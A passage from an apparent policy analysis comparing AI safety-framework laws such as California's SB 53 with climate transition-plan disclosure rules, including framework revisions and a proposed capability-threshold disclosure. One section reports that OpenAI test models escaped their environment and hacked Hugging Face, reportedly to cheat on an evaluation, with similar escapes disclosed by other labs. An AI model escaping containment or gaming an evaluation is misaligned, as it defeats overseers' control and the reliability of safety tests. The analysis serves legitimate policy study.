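Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The second was that politics in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and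 growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. A RAND study had found security against the most capable government hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's underlying worry was that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning predicts it, because a company has less reason to look for expensive findings if it must act on them.

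Critics saw the change as a retreat. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They note that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They think it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour, though they worry that other developers will weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

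The footnote made the old promise less firm than many readers had thought, but the promise still had some value. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to announce that a competitor was behaving dangerously, and it had committed to pressing the US government to act. Under version 3.0, it can release a model with a report explaining why, which will probably attract much less attention.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its voluntary policy, because that policy is not its framework under the Act. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it had said that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It did explain the rewrite publicly and at length. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

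### Changes that readers would miss

Developers' public explanations of changes to their frameworks can leave out a lot. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the available versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn of each significant change. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

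Eight of the revisions came with an explanation. These eight revisions contained 392 significant changes, including new commitments. Developers did not mention 30 per cent of the changes in their explanations, and for another 34 per cent they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. Weakened commitments lacked a clear explanation more often than strengthened ones (70 per cent compared with 52 per cent). xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

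Google DeepMind once set its threshold for dangerous help with AI research at "substantially accelerating" progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the number and the dates, leaving only a comparison with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders could have tried to check whether progress had doubled, but they can't check the new threshold without first agreeing on what "substantially" means.

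Anthropic's February rewrite contained 86 significant changes. In explaining them, Anthropic omitted 27 and only hinted at another 31. One of the omitted changes ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The explanations did not become clearer after SB 53 took effect. In revisions completed before January 2026, 60 per cent of changes lacked a clear explanation, compared with 67 per cent in later revisions. This is weak evidence about the Act, because it compares three earlier revisions with five later ones. One of the five is a revision of Anthropic's voluntary policy, and another is from Naver, a South Korean company that the Act may not cover.

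The coding also involved a lot of judgement. Zhu was the only human coder and used Claude, Anthropic's model, for the first pass and the later checks. The checks agreed well on whether a commitment had changed but less well on whether the developer had announced it. Zhu has no figures for revisions to other kinds of regulated document, so it is unclear whether these percentages are unusually high.

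The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the first three from the site that hosts the framework. Readers can see which changes Anthropic reports but cannot compare the texts. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the new version and justify the change, but this doesn't give readers the old version. A marked-up copy would let them compare the two. Anthropic has published one for five of the seven revisions of its voluntary policy that Zhu examined, but not for the February rewrite.

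### Incidents outside the reporting duty

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI itself revealed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules.

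Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The Act counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone is hurt, and nobody was hurt in this case. The state evidently did not think the hack qualified under the Act's rule on deceptive models either.

The injury requirement makes reporting depend partly on luck. The same containment failure could have led the models into a hospital's network instead of a software platform's. If patients had been injured, OpenAI would have had to report it, even though the weakness in its test environment would have been the same. An aviation regulator needs reports of near collisions as well as crashes. Near misses are likewise among the most useful events to record under a law that is supposed to give legislators evidence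 before a disaster.

A definition based on what the model did would have covered the hack. OpenAI has since asked for a definition that covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would also bring more reports, many of them trivial, which officials would have to sort. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list this sorting among the choices California still has to make.

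Besides the reporting duty, SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks might also have applied. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the escaped model seemed to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires certain safeguards before development can continue. The founder of the Midas Project agreed.

Even if they were right, OpenAI may not have broken the law. By July, its SB 53 framework was the one it had published in May. The highest cyber tier in that document repeats the "Critical" definition word for word, but the document allows OpenAI to continue developing such a model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The document also covers internal models only "in some cases". A warning might have appeared in the confidential summaries of internal risks that OpenAI must send the state.

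In August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI seems to have held back after a model crossed one of its own thresholds, but SB 53 may have had little to do with the decision. The hack had put OpenAI's security in the news only weeks earlier, and the rule about safeguards before further development comes from the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework.

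## The climate and AI rules compared

The table compares the climate and AI rules. The UK column combines the listing rule with the Taskforce's voluntary headings. New York and Illinois share a column because their laws are very similar.

| | UK | IFRS S2 | ESRS E1 (revised) | EU Article 22 (repealed) | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
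| Must a plan exist? | No, but a listed company must explain why it has published none | No | No, but a company without one must say so, and whether and when it will adopt one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Must the company follow it? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to it, but only a breach of the AI Act can bring a fine |
| Prescribed structure | 19 voluntary headings | Assumptions, dependencies, progress, details of each target | Key features of the plan, details of each target | Five-yearly targets, actions, investment, board's role | Ten matters | The same ten, "in detail" in New York | Detailed commitments on risk tiers, forecasts, safeguards and roles |
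| Adequacy benchmark | None | None | 1.5°C, for disclosure only | 1.5°C, through best efforts | None | None | State of the art, and a justification to the AI Office |
| Common metrics | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Tonnes | Tonnes | Tonnes | None | None | None, but each developer's tiers must be measurable |
| Main audience | Investors | Investors, lenders, other creditors | Investors and people the company affects | Supervisors | The public | The public and state offices | AI Office |
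| Assurance or audit | Optional | Each country decides | Limited assurance | None of its own | None | Yearly audit in Illinois only | Outside testing in most cases |
| Changing the plan | No rule | Explain revised targets | Explain progress; keep the base year unless the target or its boundary changes | Yearly update that still aims at 1.5°C | Publish and justify within 30 days | As in California | Tell the AI Office within five business days |
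| Liability relief | For directors, in the strategic report | Each country decides; Australia limits lawsuits for a time | None in the standard | No right to damages under the directive | For reasonable statements made in good faith | As in California | Signatories can expect smaller fines |
| Maximum penalty | FCA sanctions | Each country decides | Each country decides | At least 5% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

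Unlike S2 and E1, SB 53 requires a developer to follow its plan, but it specifies the plan's contents in far less detail than E1 does. Under E1, a company with an emissions target must disclose the amount in tonnes, the share of its emissions that the target covers, the base year, and the method and scenarios used to set the target. SB 53 deals with capability thresholds in one sentence.

A steelmaker can publish a precise target under E1 because missing it is not a breach, whereas SB 53 gives developers a reason to be vague because they can be penalized for not following their own frameworks. Article 22 would have required companies to write detailed plans and carry them out. Among the rules still in force, the EU Code comes closest to requiring both, but outsiders may never see the frameworks written under it.

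CSIS compared nine AI bills, codes and proposals and found that the most demanding bills had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law. Legislators also dropped demanding requirements from climate law, but there they removed the duty to follow the plan. Cost probably explains part of the difference. Following a transition plan can mean buying a new furnace, whereas most large AI developers had already written safety rules that they could follow without giving up much. The duty to follow those rules may meet more resistance once it forces a developer to hold back a valuable model.

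### A capability threshold in the style of E1

The second of SB 53's ten matters, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is how a developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer can answer without naming a test or a score. Drafted in the style of E1, the item might read:

For each type of catastrophic risk, the developer shall disclose:

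- its threshold, as a result on a named test of the model without safeguards
- the baseline result, whom or what the developer tested to get it, and when
- when it expects a model to reach the threshold, and when the matching safeguards will be ready
- its key assumptions, including how the test relates to real harm
- the share of its frontier models it has tested, including those only its staff use
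- its latest result and the progress since last year
- how the threshold compares with a recognised limit on risk

A developer without a threshold shall say so, and state whether and when it expects to set one.

Most of these points have a counterpart in EFRAG's text. Testing a model without its safeguards separates the danger from the measures meant to contain it, much as E1 excludes carbon credits from emissions targets. E1 also requires a recent and representative base year, which a company cannot change just to make its progress look better.

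Suppose a developer reports in December 2027 on how far its models help novices plan the making of a dangerous virus.

| Part | What the developer writes | Can a developer fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and threshold | Novices plan 40% of the steps correctly | Yes, using its own test |
| Baseline | 12%, for novices with only a search engine, March 2026 | Yes, if it ran that test |
| Dates | Threshold reached by June 2028, safeguards ready by March 2028 | Only as a rough forecast |
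| Assumptions | Planning on paper predicts success in a laboratory; better questioning would add at most 8 points | Yes, but the first is very hard to check |
| Coverage | Five of six frontier models | Yes |
| Progress | 29%, up from 18% last year | Yes, after retesting the old model |
| Recognised limit | None exists | No |

The progress figure could mislead if the developer's testing has improved. Suppose the developer has become better at questioning its models, and last year's model now scores 23 per cent instead of 18. Only 6 of the 11 points then come from the new model, and the other 5 come from better testing. Companies reporting on climate face a milder version of this problem. EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS Delegated Act* (2026) notes that companies that change which operations they count may have to recalculate earlier emissions and reset their baselines. AI developers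 would have to recalculate earlier scores and reset their baselines almost every year.

The forecast is even less certain. With the 8-point margin, the new model counts as 37 per cent, 3 points below the threshold. At 6 points a year, the next model would reach it in about six months, but a new model can improve much faster than the one before it. The forecast would also be safer in the report on each model than in the framework, where somebody might argue that the duty to comply had turned a prediction into a promise.

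A developer could still complete most of the table from tests it already runs. *What Can AI Learn from Accounting Standards?* (2025) recommends starting this way, by requiring developers to disclose the measurement and control methods they already use. Nobody can fill in the last row until an official body sets a limit. Readers could compare two developers' scores only if both used the same test.

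Some risks may have no usable test. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide for companies, warns that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects are poorly suited to numerical measures. For those risks, the most useful part of the data point may be its last sentence, which requires a developer without a threshold to say so.

### Who else has compared them

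Few writers have compared climate plan rules directly with the laws on safety frameworks. Published work mostly compares AI with climate or financial reporting more broadly. The two tables above are therefore original analysis of the legal texts.

In the closest comparison, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each one acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none of the risks, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 per cent. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged the risk of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

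Saeri and colleagues argue that AI reporting is where climate reporting was before the TCFD published its recommendations in 2017. Climate reporting went from scattered voluntary statements to systematic measurement, then a common framework and finally a legal duty, and they think AI reporting could do the same. They propose three layers of disclosure. Every large company would report on a few common risks and on the risks to which its industry is vulnerable, and companies that develop or use AI would also report on the risks they are responsible for in that role. A large bank, for example, would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks as a common risk and on fraud as a risk to its industry. If it deploys AI, it would also report on the risks of several AI systems interacting.

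The study's findings support prescribed headings, since companies that chose their own topics mostly skipped the risks experts considered most severe. Its claim that mandatory reporting changes behaviour is weaker because it rests on the UK's 2013 rule, which concerned emissions figures, not plans. The sample also covers only listed companies and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so it shows more about companies that use AI than about those SB 53 was written for.

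The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme backed by the G7 countries, gives some idea of what happens without strict headings. Brookings (2026) found that its flexibility had attracted a range of organisations but made their reports hard to compare. A new version in May 2026 replaced open questions with structured ones, but according to Saeri and colleagues, a company could still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

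Partnership on AI would use the existing reporting standards instead of creating new ones. Its guide has the same four parts as S2 and the European standards: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. According to the guide, the European standards already require a company to report on AI if AI is material and no specific standard covers it. A large AI developer subject to the CSRD may therefore have to describe its AI risks in the same document as its transition plan.

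Annual reports are a poor source of information about AI accidents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 UK annual reports and found passages about harm from AI in only seven. It attributes this to companies reporting incidents elsewhere, and cautions that disclosure is not the same as having controls.

ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* argues that climate reporting built support gradually, but that part of the later backlash came from frameworks that expanded beyond financial questions and from too many overlapping initiatives. SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk offers some protection against similar expansion. AI rules already overlap, however, and one developer may have to comply with the rules of three states and the EU.

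The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on a different climate policy, the cap that the EU has set on industrial emissions since 2005. The early caps were too loose and permit prices crashed, but regulators tightened them, and the emissions covered have since fallen by about 47 per cent. The cap did not cause all of that fall, but it shows that governments have had stronger tools than disclosure. However, a cap requires a unit of measurement, and AI risk has none comparable to a tonne of emissions.

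### No common unit and no agreed goal

The most obvious objection to copying E1 is that AI risk has no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever steelmaker emits it, and a company can add up its tonnes, but nobody can add a score on a virus test to a score on a hacking test. Climate policy also has a temperature goal, from which analysts can work out how fast an industry should cut its emissions.

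Both advantages are smaller for an individual company than they look. The revised E1 lets companies choose how to decide which operations to count. A steelmaker that half-owns a plant but doesn't run it might include some of the plant's direct emissions under one method and none under another. EY notes that the final standard still does not define compatibility with 1.5°C.

AI developers could start with a measure much narrower than a unit for all harm. If they all ran the same virus test in the same way, readers could compare their models without knowing how many deaths a given score implied. This would partly make up for the lack of a common unit, but there would still be no agreed goal. Legislators would have to decide what score is too high without an equivalent of the Paris Agreement to derive it from.

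### Different readers, and far fewer companies

S2 was written for investors, who can sell a company's shares if its plan looks poor. Safety frameworks have a different readership. Partnership on AI, in its own general analysis, counts investors as primary readers of financial filings and sustainability statements, and safety researchers as only occasional readers. It counts regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers as primary readers of the technical documents that developers publish with their models.

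Some of these readers have as much power as shareholders. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer, and a bank can buy its AI model from another developer. American factories also seem to have responded to climate reporting mainly because managers could see their competitors' emissions, and AI developers watch each other closely. The different readership is therefore a reason to change what the documents contain, since researchers need to know how a developer ran a test, including details an investor would probably skip.

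EFRAG collected 905 sustainability statements in one year, whereas only twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Twelve is too few to calculate a meaningful industry average or to measure a law's effect by comparing large groups of companies. Standard data points are also less useful for AI frameworks, since their main purpose is to let readers compare hundreds of documents without studying each one.

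One official could read all twelve developers' safety frameworks in full and ask each developer about the gaps. That favours the EU's approach to banks, in which supervisors examine each bank's plan and can demand changes. The climate model, with standard reports for a large audience, better suits the thousands of companies that use AI, which Saeri and colleagues studied.

### Harm from a single event

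The steelmaker's new furnace will cut emissions by 1.6 million tonnes a year, so opening it three years late would add 4.8 million tonnes. The company can offset that by closing its other furnace, which emits 2 million tonnes a year, about two and a half years early. A developer whose model helps someone release a virus cannot make up for the harm later, and its yearly progress report may come too late to be useful.

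*Governing the Unprecedented*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even the best comparisons of climate and AI underestimate how quickly AI risks develop. One study it criticises rated AI's economic stakes as "low to medium". The post calls for licensing before release, which reporting would not replace.

This is a good argument against relying on yearly reports but a weaker one against self-written plans, because a safety framework can require action before a release, such as the promised four weeks of outside testing. Part of E1 even suits sudden and irreversible harm. Its heading on locked-in emissions covers what a company's existing assets will go on emitting. In AI, the closest equivalent is a model whose weights the developer has published, since nobody can recall the copies. The law could require developers to explain in their frameworks how they would deal with a danger they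 discovered only after publishing the weights.

Legislators can also collect evidence before a disaster happens. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people could predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. They also cite the oil industry's early climate forecasts, though they do not assume AI companies share the industry's motives.

### Secrecy and speed

A steelmaker that publishes its furnace plans may help a competitor, whereas an AI developer that published its full virus test might help someone build a weapon. E1 allows companies to withhold information for commercial reasons, and readers can be sceptical when they do. Readers can much less easily dispute a developer's claim that it is withholding information to protect the public.

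Cybersecurity rules offer one way to divide information between the public and regulators. Listed companies in the United States must describe publicly how they manage cyber risks, while details of vulnerabilities go to regulators in confidence. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) also draws lessons from cybersecurity on materiality and incident reporting. For the virus test, the developer could publish the threshold, the result and the date, and share the questions and the methods that defeated its filter only with officials. Saeri and colleagues insist that confidential reports should add to public ones, not replace them, because investors, researchers and the public need public information to compare companies. If the developer had good reason to withhold an exact score, it could publish whether the model had crossed the threshold and let an auditor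 confirm it.

Annual reports may also be too infrequent for AI. A blast furnace lasts for decades, so a yearly update on plans to replace it is enough. But an AI developer may release several models in a year, and its annual report could describe a model it has already withdrawn. SB 53 and the EU Code partly solve this by tying reports to releases.

Tests also become outdated quickly. Once models score 95 per cent on the virus test, it can no longer measure much improvement, and the developer will need a harder one. Statisticians have the same problem when they replace goods in a price index, and they often measure the old and new versions together for a period. A developer could likewise run both tests on the same model and publish both results. If the model scores 95 per cent on the old test and 50 per cent on the new one, readers can see that a later score of 60 per cent on the new test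 is an increase in danger, not a fall from 95. The developer would also have to explain what score on the new test corresponds to the old 40 per cent threshold, which would make it harder to relax the threshold unnoticed.
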